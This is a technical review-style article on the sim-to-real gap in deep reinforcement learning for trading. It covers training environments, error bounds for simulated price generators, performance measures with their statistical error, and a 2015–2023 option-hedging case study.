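# The sim-to-real gap in deep reinforcement learning for portfolio management and trading

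## Training environments for trading agents and what transfer means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, the learned rule that chooses the agent's actions based on what it observes. Researchers began applying reinforcement learning to finance in the mid-1990s, but most of the work is recent. Of the 167 publications reviewed in *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024), nearly three quarters date from 2016 or later. A common task is portfolio management, in which the agent repeatedly divides a sum of money among assets such as stocks, bonds or cryptocurrencies.

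A trading agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, which would be expensive with real money. Developers therefore train it in an artificial environment built from recorded prices, computer-generated prices or a simulated exchange before letting it trade in the real market, where it often does worse. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in its training environment and in the real market.

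The term "sim-to-real gap" comes from robotics, where engineers train controllers in simulation because physical trials are slow and can damage the machine. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1995 paper by Jakobi and colleagues for the older term "reality gap". They treat stock and energy markets as a separate difficulty because the learner may have to rely on existing data, with no way to gather new observations. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *FinRL-Meta*, a paper on an open-source library of trading environments, described a "simulation-to-reality gap" in finance and attributed it to noisy data, records that omit delisted companies, and overfitting to historical tests. Ndikum and Ndikum (2024), in *Advancing Investment Frontiers*, presented their study as the first to bring sim-to-real methods from robotics into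 finance, although *FinRL-Meta* had used the term two years earlier. Some papers use the term more narrowly. In *OOM-RL* (2026), it means the failure of policies trained without trading frictions, but omitting frictions is only one of several causes of the gap.

### One portfolio step

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action; the environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017) applies this form to a portfolio of eleven cryptocurrencies plus Bitcoin, which serves as cash. The state consists of the high, low and closing prices of the last 50 half-hour periods and the portfolio weights from the previous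 step. The action is a new set of nonnegative weights that add up to one. Other designs add trading volume, company accounts or news sentiment to the state, and some replace weights with orders to buy, sell or hold. In every design, the agent sees only part of the market.

For example, an agent begins a step with $5,500 in a stock fund and $4,900 in a bond fund, $10,400 in all, so its weights are 0.529 and 0.471. The policy maps recent prices and these weights to new weights of 0.70 and 0.30. The agent must then sell about $1,780 of bonds and buy about as much stock. It pays a 0.25% fee on both the sale and the purchase, the rate that Jiang and colleagues used.

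The exact fee is slightly awkward to compute, because the target holdings depend on the portfolio's value after the fee. Jiang and colleagues solve for it by repeated approximation, starting from a simple estimate of the fraction lost:

fraction lost ≈ c × Σ|w′ᵢ − wᵢ|

Here c is the fee rate, w′ᵢ is the weight of asset i before the trade, and wᵢ is its weight afterwards. In the example, this gives 0.0025 × (0.171 + 0.171) = 0.000856, or $8.90, which matches the exact solution to the cent. The remaining fraction, μ, is 0.999144. The stock fund then falls 5% and the bond fund rises 1%.

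| | Stock fund | Bond fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | $5,500.00 | $4,900.00 | $10,400.00 |
| After the trade and fee | $7,273.77 | $3,117.33 | $10,391.10 |
| After the price move | $6,910.08 | $3,148.50 | $10,058.58 |
| Same price move, no trade | $5,225.00 | $4,949.00 | $10,174.00 |

The reward is the logarithm of the growth in wealth, ln(μ × Σ yᵢwᵢ), where yᵢ is the new price of asset i divided by its old price. In this example, it is ln(10,058.58 / 10,400) = −0.0334. Logarithms add up across steps, so an agent that maximizes its total reward also maximizes its final wealth. (Jiang and colleagues count each fee with the price move before the trade instead of the one after it, which barely changes the total over a long run.) The next state contains the new prices and the weights 0.687 and 0.313.

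This arithmetic assumes that the order fills completely at the last recorded price and does not move that price. Jiang and colleagues state both assumptions and chose the most heavily traded coins to make them more plausible.

### Replay, synthetic prices and interactive simulation

A replay environment feeds recorded prices to the agent one period at a time and applies the accounting above. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2019) calls it by far the most common method. Its great advantage is that the prices are real. But it offers only one history, which does not react to the agent, so a policy can learn to exploit price patterns that would have changed had anyone traded on them. Simple versions also fill orders at prices nobody could have obtained. In the paper's sample order book, the best bid is $585.33 and the best ask is $585.94. A replay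 that trades at the midpoint understates the cost of buying and later selling by 61 cents per share, about 0.1% of the price, which adds up quickly for an agent that trades every half hour.

More detailed replays work with individual orders. Balch and colleagues ran one hour of recorded trading, 86,615 order messages, through a program that matches buyers with sellers as an exchange does, and let an experimental agent place orders among them. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) uses the same hybrid design, in which the agents' orders join a fixed stream of recorded ones. An agent can use up the orders waiting in the book, so a large purchase costs more per unit than a small one, but the recorded messages stay the same whatever the agent does. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes historical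 data more generally because researchers must insert the agent's fills artificially and still miss the responses of other participants.

A synthetic price generator replaces historical prices with simulated ones from a model fitted to them. The model may be a stochastic process (a formula for random price moves) or a neural network that learns to imitate price series. It can produce as many price histories as training requires, including crashes that never happened. But the simulated prices lack any feature of real prices that the model fails to capture, and an agent with millions of attempts can easily find patterns that exist only in the generator. In most generators, as in replay, the agent's orders don't affect prices.

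In an interactive simulator, prices respond to the agent's orders. One way to build one is to fill an artificial exchange with other traders. Balch and colleagues used hundreds of very simple ones, which place partly random orders around a noisy estimate of the stock's value. They concede the main weakness of this approach, which is that nobody can be sure the resulting market is realistic. Another way is to model the flow of orders statistically. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, used two years of data to estimate how often orders arrive, trade or are cancelled in each state of the order book, and added a feedback term through which past trades influence later ones. Both simulators are limited for portfolio work because they model a single stock over seconds or minutes, while a portfolio manager needs many assets that move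 together over months or years.

*A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that published studies rely mostly on replay or designed simulators, and rarely on the real market.

### When recorded prices can score any policy

Replay can work for trading because past prices can be enough to calculate the results of actions the agent did not take. In the last row of the table above, the agent traded, but the same two price changes are enough to work out what it would have had if it had not traded. In most other reinforcement learning problems, a log of past behaviour shows only what followed from the actions taken. The record of a chess game, for example, does not show how the game would have gone after a different tenth move.

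Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, state the condition that makes this legitimate. They split the state into a part x that the agent controls and a series of exogenous inputs ξ, which affect the outcome but which the agent's actions do not affect. In trading, x is the holdings and cash, and ξ is the prices. Two things must hold:

- the next input ξₜ depends on earlier inputs and not on the agent's action aₜ;
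- the next system state follows a known rule, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, ξ₁…ξₜ, aₜ), and the reward follows a known rule too.

The only unknown is then the probability distribution of the inputs. A policy's expected reward is its average reward over input series drawn from that distribution. For any recorded series, the rules give a policy's exact reward, even if a different policy was trading when the data were recorded, so recorded prices can be used to evaluate any policy. Two policies scored on the same record also face the same market moves, which removes much of the noise from the comparison.

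The condition also makes learning more efficient. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026), whose leading example is a small investor trading one stock, bounds the total reward an agent loses while it learns. For a standard algorithm, the main term of the bound grows with the square root of (exogenous states × controllable states × actions). For the paper's algorithm, it grows with the square root of the number of exogenous states alone. The agent doesn't need to try unusual trades to learn how they affect prices, because its trades don't affect prices.

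How far the condition holds depends on the size of the orders. Bai and colleagues judge it reasonable for most portfolio studies but unsuitable for optimal execution, the task of buying or selling one large block cheaply, where the agent's own effect on the price is the main problem. They add that many execution papers still replay historical prices. This distinction is slightly too strict, since, as Maran and colleagues point out, under mild assumptions one can charge the agent for its price impact through the reward without changing the price series.

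Replay gives an exact score on past prices, but the condition does not guarantee that the future will resemble the record, because exogenous prices can still change their behaviour. Sinclair and colleagues assume that the recorded series are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the policy will face the same distribution later. Even then, they call generalizing from the sample challenging because the inputs are so variable. Financial data violate both assumptions. Twenty years of daily prices cut into one-year pieces give twenty series, all from one stretch of history, and *FinRL-Meta* (2021), the first paper on that library, warned that such data may not reflect future markets.

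The condition also does not ensure that the record is sound. Jiang and colleagues ranked coins by trading volume just before each test began, because a later ranking would have indirectly given the agent information about which coins were about to become popular.

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) relied on the same condition for inventory control at Amazon, namely that customer demand and supplier delays do not depend on how much stock the retailer orders. The historical data also had to be corrected first, because a warehouse records no sales of a product that has run out. The learned policy then outperformed a classical ordering rule and other reinforcement learning methods, both in simulation and in real-world deployment. A trading firm would learn less from a deployment of the same length, because a large retailer's many products provide many fairly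 independent outcomes, whereas the assets in a portfolio tend to rise and fall together.

### From the simulator to real money

Liu and colleagues describe the usual order of work. Developers train the agent, adjust its settings on a validation period, test it on historical data, and finally deploy it in paper or live trading. Four of these stages yield a performance figure that matters for the gap:

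1. performance in the training simulator;
2. a held-out historical test, on recorded prices from a period not used in training;
3. paper trading, on live prices with imaginary money and assumed fills;
4. live trading, with real money and real fills.

Write J for any one performance measure, computed the same way at every stage for the same unchanged policy. The total gap is then a sum of three differences:

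J(simulator) − J(live) = [J(simulator) − J(historical test)] + [J(historical test) − J(paper)] + [J(paper) − J(live)]

The middle terms cancel, so the identity always holds. Suppose a policy's Sharpe ratio, the measure of return per unit of risk defined below, is 2.0 in the simulator, 1.2 in the historical test, 0.7 in paper trading and 0.4 live. The total gap of 1.6 is the sum of the drops between successive stages, which are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

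The simulator-to-history difference includes errors from the price generator, if one was used, and the effects of overfitting to the training data. The history-to-paper difference reflects changes in the market since the test period, data that reach the agent later or in rougher form than the cleaned historical file, and the developers' habit of keeping the version that happened to score best. Real fills do not contribute to it, because neither stage has any. The paper-to-live difference cleanly isolates execution effects (fees, partial fills and the agent's own effect on prices) only when both accounts run over the same dates. Any of the three differences can be negative, since a policy may run in a more favorable market than the one it trained in. A study that stops at the held-out historical test measures only the simulator-to-history difference, even if it uses real prices.

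*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), which concerns agents built on large general-purpose models, instead divides the gap by whether the mismatch is in observation, action, transition or reward. In trading, these might be a delayed price feed, an order that does not fill, prices that move differently than in training, and a reward that omits a cost. One mismatch can enter at more than one stage, so the two divisions complement each other.

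### Performance measures and their error

Total return is the growth in portfolio value over the whole test. It doesn't account for risk, so studies also report other measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. Analysts usually annualize a daily ratio by multiplying it by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in portfolio value from a peak to a later low. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. At the 5% level, for a year of daily returns, it is roughly the average loss on the thirteen worst days. Turnover is the amount traded relative to the size of the portfolio. In the worked example it was 34% in one step, counting both the sale and the purchase, or 17% counting only one.

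Any Sharpe ratio from a finite test is an estimate. If returns are independent and roughly normal, its standard error over n periods is approximately

SE ≈ √((1 + SR²/2) / n)

with SR measured per period. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the average return, and the SR²/2 from uncertainty about the standard deviation. For daily data SR is small and the first part dominates. A strategy with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 has a daily ratio of 0.063, and after one year its standard error is also 0.063, or 1.0 when annualized. It takes nearly four years of such returns before the estimate stands two standard errors above zero. Three months of trading leave an annualized standard error of about 2. Fat-tailed or correlated returns can make matters worse.

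The standard error formula is a useful check on published comparisons. Bai and colleagues score each study by its "RL premium", the Sharpe ratio of the learned policy minus that of the best conventional strategy, divided by the conventional strategy's ratio. For Jiang and colleagues, the half-hourly ratios are 0.087 and 0.012, a premium of 6.25. Their 50-day test has about 2,400 half hours, so the standard error is near 0.02. The learned policy's ratio is more than four standard errors above zero, but the conventional strategy's is smaller than its standard error, and dividing by it makes the premium nearly meaningless. Annualized, 0.087 becomes about 11.5, which is so high that readers should suspect the assumption of free, instant fills in small cryptocurrencies before crediting the policy.

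The same arithmetic limits how precisely anyone can measure the gap. The annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 in a one-year historical test and about 2 in three months of paper trading. Because the two periods are separate, the difference between the ratios has a standard error of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, which is too large to detect a true difference of 0.5. Running paper and live accounts side by side gives a much more precise comparison. The accounts hold nearly the same positions on the same days, so subtracting one's daily return from the other's cancels most of the market's noise, and a few months can be enough to measure execution costs.

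## Errors in the simulated price process

A simulated market may, for example, have average returns that are too high, crashes that are too rare, or assets that are too weakly correlated. Such errors make the simulator mispredict what a given policy will earn, which widens the sim-to-real gap but does not lose money by itself. They also lead training to select a policy that suits the simulated market better than the real one, which loses money. To isolate these two effects, assume for now that the real market follows a fixed probability distribution and that the agent's orders don't move prices, so the only errors are in the simulated returns.

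### How errors add up over a year

Let q be the real probabilities of the next period's returns after a given price history, and q̂ the simulated ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a daily fall of more than 2% has a 5% chance in reality and a 3% chance in the simulator, the distance is at least 0.02. Suppose the distance is at most ε for every price history, and the reward in each period lies between 0 and 1.

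Now fix a policy. The same returns lead to the same holdings and rewards in both markets, so the policy's expected reward can differ only because the two markets produce return histories with different probabilities. Imagine drawing a simulated and a real history side by side, in a way that makes them agree as often as possible. In each period they part with a probability of at most ε, so after t periods they have parted with a probability of at most tε. The reward in period t depends on the first t returns and cannot change by more than 1, so its expected value differs by at most tε. Adding up T periods gives

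|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T+1)/2

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) treats errors in rewards and transitions separately. In trading, an error in the simulated return affects both, because the next return determines this period's reward and the state in which the next period begins.

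For 252 trading days, the bound is 31,878ε. Total reward lies between 0 and 252, so it can't differ by more than 252 between two markets, and the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 2/253, or about 0.008. Two normal distributions of daily returns with annual volatilities of 16% and 16.3% are already farther apart than that.

The sum overcounts because a simulated history that has diverged from the real one cannot diverge again. Lobel and Parr correct for this by replacing tε with 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. At ε = 0.008, the bound falls from 255 to 144, still more than half the possible range. For the version of the problem that discounts future rewards, they prove that no better bound exists under the same assumptions, by constructing two environments that reach it. A trading equivalent would be an asset that pays 1 every day in the real market but has a probability ε of failing permanently on each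 simulated day. At ε = 0.008, it has a 13% chance of surviving the simulated year. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), improvements must come from how developers train the simulator rather than from sharper analysis, because the bound is tight.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a refined version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states the policy meets in the simulator instead of the worst error anywhere. A badly modelled state therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy meets it there.

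The bound compares one policy's value in the simulated and real markets. The money lost by choosing the wrong policy can be up to twice the bound, because the simulator may undervalue the policy that is best in the real market and overvalue the one that training selects. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most the sum of those two errors.

### A drift error that cancels the benefit of investing

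Drift, the average return, is the hardest feature of a price series to estimate and one of the most important for choosing a position. Consider an agent that divides its money between cash and one stock fund with an annual volatility σ of 16%. Let μ be the fund's average return above cash and w the share of wealth in the fund. A common way to value a position is to subtract a penalty for risk from the expected return:

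value = wμ − (γ/2)w²σ²

The best position is μ/(γσ²), the expected return μ divided by the product of risk aversion γ, which is 2 in this example, and variance σ². In *Deep Reinforcement Trading with Predictable Returns*, Brini and Tantari (2021) compare learned policies with a version of this rule extended to many assets and trading costs.

Suppose the fund earns 8% above cash in the simulator but only 4% in the real market. An agent that learns the simulator perfectly borrows to put 1.56 times its wealth into the fund, which is twice the best position in the real market.

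| Share of wealth in the fund | Value in the simulator | Value in the real market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all cash) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.78 (best in the real market) | 4.69% | 1.56% |
| 1.00 (no borrowing allowed) | 5.44% | 1.44% |
| 1.56 (best in the simulator) | 6.25% | 0% |

Doubling the best position doubles the expected return but quadruples the risk penalty, and the two then cancel exactly. The agent therefore gets none of the 6.25% annual benefit predicted in simulation. A ban on borrowing would have preserved most of the benefit, so policies restricted to nonnegative weights that sum to one are less exposed to this mistake.

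The Sharpe ratio does not show that the position is too large. It is 0.50 in the simulator and 0.25 in the real market, but every positive position in the fund, including the best one, has a real Sharpe ratio of 0.25.

More careful estimation would not have prevented the error. The standard error of an average annual return is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, so at 16% volatility, ten years of data give a standard error of 16/√10, or about 5 percentage points. An estimate of 8% is therefore compatible with a true value of 4%. Separating the two by two standard errors would take 64 years of data, and using hourly prices would not shorten this, because the precision depends on the length of the record. Volatility is much easier to estimate, since ten years of daily prices give a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points.

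In this model, the value lost to an error in the drift is the square of the error divided by 2γσ². An investor who sets positions from an N-year average return therefore loses 1/(2γN) a year on average. With ten years of data, the loss is 2.5%, more than the 1.56% the best position is worth, so holding cash would have been better on average. The average loss equals the value of the best position at 16 years, whatever the risk aversion. An agent trained on a replay of those ten years has the same problem, because their average return is part of every reward it receives.

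A synthetic price generator can't correct its own errors by producing more data. Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, prove this for averages, variances, correlations and similar statistics. As the synthetic sample grows, a statistic computed from it converges to the generator's own value. If that value is farther from the truth than some tolerance, the probability that the estimate lies within the tolerance falls to zero. For example, a generator fitted to ten good years might have an average return of 8% when the true average is lower. Simulating a million years of returns would then give a very precise estimate of 8%. Cetingoz and Lehalle mention a rule of thumb from statistics to generate about as many observations as the original sample contains. Thirty years of daily returns is about 7,500 observations, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning usually uses.

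### How much the bound overstates

The bound can also be compared with an exact answer in the drift example. If returns are normally distributed, the daily distributions under 8% and 4% drift are 0.0063 apart in total variation. Over 252 days, the bound allows a difference of about 200 units of reward out of a possible 252.

To convert rewards to returns, suppose the portfolio's daily return always lies between −10% and +10%, and rescale it to a reward between 0 and 1. One unit of reward is then 20 percentage points of return. For an agent that holds the fund, the true difference is 4 percentage points a year, or 0.2 units, so the bound is a thousand times too large.

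Much of the bound's looseness comes from adding up the daily errors. The simulation lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has two parts, one that compares the probabilities of entire histories and one that breaks this comparison into errors at each step. In the worst case for the second part, the daily distances add up, which would put the distance between the probabilities of entire histories at 1.58 after a year, even though it can't exceed 1. With a constant drift error, that distance instead grows roughly with the square root of time and reaches 0.10, which lowers the bound from 200 to about 17.

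All the results in this section are upper bounds. A small bound guarantees that a policy will transfer well, but a large one does not show whether it will. A difference that looks small on the bound's scale can still be harmful, since 0.2 units out of 252 was enough to erase the whole benefit of investing.

### A bound for vine-copula generators

Gelissen and Yuan derive a guarantee for generators based on vine copulas in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A copula describes how several variables move together, separately from how each one behaves alone. A vine copula builds this description from functions of two variables at a time. For seven assets arranged in a row, it needs 21 such functions on six levels. The lowest level links the six pairs of neighbours. The next links assets two places apart, given the return of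 the asset between them, and so on up to a single function for the two assets at the ends, given the other five. To simulate a month, the generator draws one asset's return, then draws each remaining return given those already drawn.

This structure passes errors upward. The inputs to each level are conditional probabilities calculated from the levels below, so a wrong parameter for two neighbouring assets distorts every later calculation that uses them. Gelissen and Yuan trace these effects through to the portfolio under four main assumptions:

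- The agent's trades do not affect returns, and no single period can wipe out the portfolio.
- Each two-asset function belongs to a known family with parameters in a limited range, and its steepness near the extremes stays within a limit set by a constant A. Three widely used families, the Gaussian, Student-t and Clayton copulas, qualify.
- No parameter is off by more than ε, at any date and after any history. This ε is an error in a parameter, such as a correlation, and not the total variation distance used above.
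- One number, ζ, covers everything else that is wrong with the generator, including the distributions of the individual assets and the choice of structure.

Under these assumptions, the total variation distance between the real and simulated returns of one period, for d assets, is at most

½(ζ + 8ᵈ Aᵈ⁻¹ ε^(1/(2d−1)))

The exponent comes from a trade-off. Each level of the vine can magnify the error, and the magnification gets worse closer to extreme returns. Gelissen and Yuan therefore bound the error separately in a thin region of extreme returns, of width τ. Up to constants, the error is ε/τᵈ⁻¹ outside this region and √τ inside it. Setting the two equal gives an error of ε^(1/(2d−1)).

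For seven assets the exponent is 1/13, so the parameter error must be 2¹³, or 8,192, times smaller to halve this term. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as it is for most estimates, that requires about 67 million times as much data. The table also makes favorable assumptions, since it uses the smallest possible constant (A = 1) and assumes the generator has no other errors (ζ = 0).

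| Number of assets | Exponent of ε | Reduction in ε that halves the bound | Largest ε for an informative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 8 times | about 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 1/5 | 32 times | about 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | 1/13 | 8,192 times | about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |

Computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so no fitted model could meet the requirement for seven assets. A finer version of the bound, which tracks each pair's error separately, is never larger and may be much smaller. The theorem proves that the error vanishes as the parameters approach the right values, but its numbers can't be used to certify a real seven-asset generator.

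Drift errors fall under ζ. In the earlier example, with monthly decisions, confusing a 4% drift with an 8% drift makes ζ about 0.07. The formula then bounds the monthly distance at 0.036. The true distance is 0.029, so this part of the bound is quite tight. But nobody knows ζ in practice, because computing it requires the real distribution.

Gelissen and Yuan also bound the loss from using the fitted generator to choose a policy. The loss is at most twice K_T(ζ + 8ᵈAᵈ⁻¹ε^(1/(2d−1))), plus the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best policy in the simulator. K_T depends on the horizon, the investor's attitude to risk and the penalty for large losses. For an investor who maximizes the logarithm of wealth, it grows no faster than T^(3/2), compared with T² in the elementary bound, because the errors of successive periods accumulate with the square root of time in the proof.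 They leave the size of the training shortfall for their own algorithm to future work.

### Generators that produce one period at a time

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. *Dynamic data generation and dynamic portfolio selection* (Aghapour, Bayraktar and Yuan, 2025) uses one to generate prices and proves a stability result for portfolios trained on them. The model generates one period at a time, given the periods it has already generated. The paper also uses a small example to explain why the simpler design of generating the whole price path at once can be dangerous.

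A stock costs $1 today and will certainly cost $1 tomorrow. The day after, it will cost $2 with probability 1/4, $1 with probability 1/2 and $0 with probability 1/4. The expected gain is zero, so a cautious investor should stay out. In the simulator, tomorrow's price is almost always $1.01 or $0.99. After $1.01 the final price is $2 or $1, and after $0.99 it is $1 or $0. The simulated paths are within about a cent of the real ones, but the agent can use that cent to predict where the price is going, and it learns to buy after a rise and sell short after a fall. In one simulated path out of 10,000, tomorrow's price is exactly $1 and the stock then goes to $2 three times out of four, so the agent learns to buy in that case too.

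In the real market, tomorrow's price is always exactly $1. The agent therefore follows the rule it learned from the rarest simulated case, buys about half a share and takes on risk for no expected gain. With a risk aversion of 2, this is equivalent to losing about 12% of its starting wealth. Shrinking the one-cent difference does not remove the loss.

The usual Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the simulated paths to turn them into the real ones, is only about 0.01 in this example. Aghapour and colleagues instead use the adapted Wasserstein distance, which matches paths using only what a trader would know at each date and is at least 0.7 here. Total variation would also reveal the error, but it is too strict in other cases, since a simulator that merely rounded prices differently would count as completely wrong.

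Their first main theorem bounds the adapted distance between the real and generated prices. One term in the bound on the squared distance depends on the network's error in removing noise, raised to the power 2^−(T−1), where T is the number of periods. With five periods the exponent is 1/16, so halving the term requires a network error about 65,000 times smaller, ignoring slowly changing factors. With twelve periods the exponent is 1/2,048, and the error must shrink by a factor with 617 digits. Unlike the vine bound, which gets worse as assets are added, this one gets worse as the number of decisions grows.

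Aghapour and colleagues describe this exponent as a worst case that follows from their general assumptions and their method of proof, which takes a square root at every period. Under stronger assumptions the exponent disappears, and the bound on the squared distance grows only in proportion to T. The main extra requirement is that the effect of the starting point fades over time in both the market and the generator, so that two different values today lead to more similar distributions tomorrow. Returns may behave this way, but prices that follow a random walk do not, because a $1 difference today remains a $1 difference on average.

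The generator's error also affects the portfolio. For an investor who weighs average gain against variance and has limits on positions, the loss in the real market is at most the policy's shortfall in the simulator plus a constant times the adapted distance. This bound requires a policy that responds smoothly to prices and wealth, and the constant depends on how smoothly it responds. The guarantee is much weaker for a neural network that changes its position abruptly after a one-cent move, like the agent in the example.

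### Why realistic-looking prices can still teach a bad policy

Since these bounds are too loose to certify a generator, developers compare its output with market history. They usually check some of the following features, known as stylized facts:

- **Fat tails.** Extreme returns occur much more often than a bell curve predicts.
- **Volatility clustering.** Large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction. The sizes of successive returns are correlated even when the returns themselves hardly are.
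- **The leverage effect.** Volatility tends to rise more after a fall in prices than after an equal gain.
- **Cross-asset correlation.** Some assets tend to rise and fall together, often more strongly in some periods than in others.

*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) trains agents on a generator that takes macroeconomic data as input. It compares the generated data with market history on the autocorrelations of returns and of absolute returns, the leverage effect, and correlations between instruments. Its generator comes closer to market history than five older ones on every measure. *OpenFinGym* (2026), a test suite for trading agents, also uses distances between whole paths and a "predictive score", the error of a forecasting model trained on generated prices and tested on real ones.

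None of the four features determines the drift. Adding the same small amount to every simulated return leaves the tails and the correlations between assets unchanged and barely affects the other two features, but it can raise a fund's return from 4% to 8%.

In Gelissen and Yuan's own checks, the average synthetic monthly returns were within 0.025 standard deviations of the historical averages. For a fund with 16% annual volatility, that is a gap of up to 1.4 percentage points a year, about a third of the true excess return in the drift example. The historical averages come from the 114 months used for fitting and are themselves uncertain by about 5 points a year. Policies trained only on the synthetic paths did no better than an equal-weight portfolio after adjusting for risk, and worse than policies trained on historical data, although the test covered only 22 months.

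Small errors in correlation can be costly too. Suppose two stocks have the same volatility and a true correlation of 0.90, and the generator gives 0.95. This error is slightly larger than the average of 0.039 across Gelissen and Yuan's 21 pairs. But the variance of a position that buys one stock and sells the other is proportional to one minus the correlation, so the simulator halves it. The agent then takes a position twice the best size, which wipes out the benefit of the trade, as in the drift example.

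Cetingoz and Lehalle show that this problem is inherent in the usual way of training generators. Standard portfolio rules divide expected returns by variance, so they take large positions in combinations of assets that vary little, such as the difference between two similar stocks. Generators are trained to reduce their overall distance from the data, which depends mostly on the combinations that vary a lot. In a simplified case with normally distributed returns, a linear generator with fewer sources of randomness than assets reproduces the most variable combinations exactly and gives the rest no variance. An agent could mistake those zero-variance combinations for sources of riskless profit.

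They also calculate how much a given error distorts the portfolio, measured by the squared distance from the right portfolio. If the variances along three directions are 100, 20 and 1, and the expected returns are similar, mixing up the least variable direction with the most variable one causes about 600 times as much distortion as mixing up the middle direction with the most variable one to the same degree.

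Adding realistic features to a simulator helps when the real market has them. Brini and Tantari built a simulated market with a known best strategy, then added fat tails and volatility clustering that the strategy did not allow for. Their deep reinforcement learning agents matched the strategy in the original market and beat it in the altered one. But the agents could train in the same kind of market in which they were tested, so the experiment is evidence that they adapt to the simulator's features, whether or not real prices share them.

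A more demanding check is whether the generator preserves the profits of a known trading strategy. Cetingoz and Lehalle test this with mean reversion, which buys recent losers and sells recent winners. In US stocks, this strategy has tended to make money over periods of less than a week, lose money at around a year, and make money again at three to five years. A generator can match the tails and correlations of daily returns and still miss this pattern. They also propose retraining the generator on its own output to test whether it can recover the pattern it produced. Failure shows that the model is poor, but they consider success necessary but not sufficient, since a generator can reproduce its own mistakes consistently.

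## Markets that change after training

A simulator could reproduce every statistical feature of its training period and still prepare a policy badly for the years that follow. In the drift example above, the simulator's average return was 8% above cash when the true figure was 4%. Suppose instead that the fund earned 8% above cash during the training years and only 4% afterwards. The agent again puts 1.56 times its wealth into the fund and again gains nothing from investing. This time a more accurate generator would not have helped, and neither would replaying real prices from the training years.

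A regime is a period in which returns, volatilities and correlations follow a roughly stable pattern. When the regime changes, a policy may meet new inputs, such as a level of volatility that never occurred in training. Familiar inputs may also lead to different outcomes, as when bonds that used to rise whenever stocks fell begin to fall with them. If o is what the agent observes and r is the return that follows, new inputs are a change in p(o), and changed outcomes are a change in p(r | o). A developer can detect new inputs before trading by comparing them with the training data, but this comparison doesn't reveal changed outcomes, which become apparent only through losses.

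### Option hedging from 2015 to 2023

*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) follows a learned trading rule through nine years of changing markets. The agent holds a call option on the S&P 500, which gains value when the index rises. Each day it hedges by choosing how much of the index to sell short to offset the option's price moves. The benchmark is the Black–Scholes delta, a formula for how much the option's price should change per dollar change in the index if volatility stays the same.

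For each test year, Zernikov trained the agent by replay on data through two years earlier, chose among versions on the year in between, and ran the chosen policy on the test year. The agent earns a fixed reward on any day without a loss, and a loss reduces that reward in proportion to its size. An episode lasts 21 trading days, and its total reward is at most about 6. The table compares the agent with Black–Scholes, and an asterisk marks differences that are significant at the 5% level.

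| Test year | Difference in reward | Variance of losses | Variance of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | +1.95* | −55%* | −16% |
| 2016 | +1.30* | −35%* | −3% |
| 2017 | +0.41* | −15%* | +21% |
| 2018 | +0.52 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | +1.21* | −43%* | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.50 | −49%* | −1% |
| 2021 | +1.67* | −36%* | +15% |
| 2022 | −1.91* | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | +0.10 | −15%* | +69%* |

In every test year, the agent on average sold less of the index than the Black–Scholes formula prescribes. This usually improves the hedge, because option prices reflect expected volatility, which tends to rise when the index falls. The call then loses less than the formula assumes, so the prescribed short position is too large.

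In 2022 the index fell 19.9%. On days when it fell, changes in expected volatility offset only 7.9% of the option's loss from the index. The index and the option fell together in 54.7% of all trading intervals, and in those intervals the agent's short position recovered 92% of the option's average loss, against 101% for Black–Scholes. The agent observes the option's strike relative to the index, its remaining life, its implied volatility (the volatility that explains its market price) and the current short position. None of these inputs shows whether volatility still rises when the index falls, so this was a case of changed outcomes.

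In 2023, by contrast, changes in the index explained 85.8% of the changes in option prices, so the Black–Scholes hedge canceled almost all of the option's moves. The agent kept its smaller hedge and had 69% more variance than the Black–Scholes hedge. Much of the extra variance came from gains, so whether the agent failed in 2023 depends on the measure. Both results held when Zernikov repeated the training twice with different random seeds.

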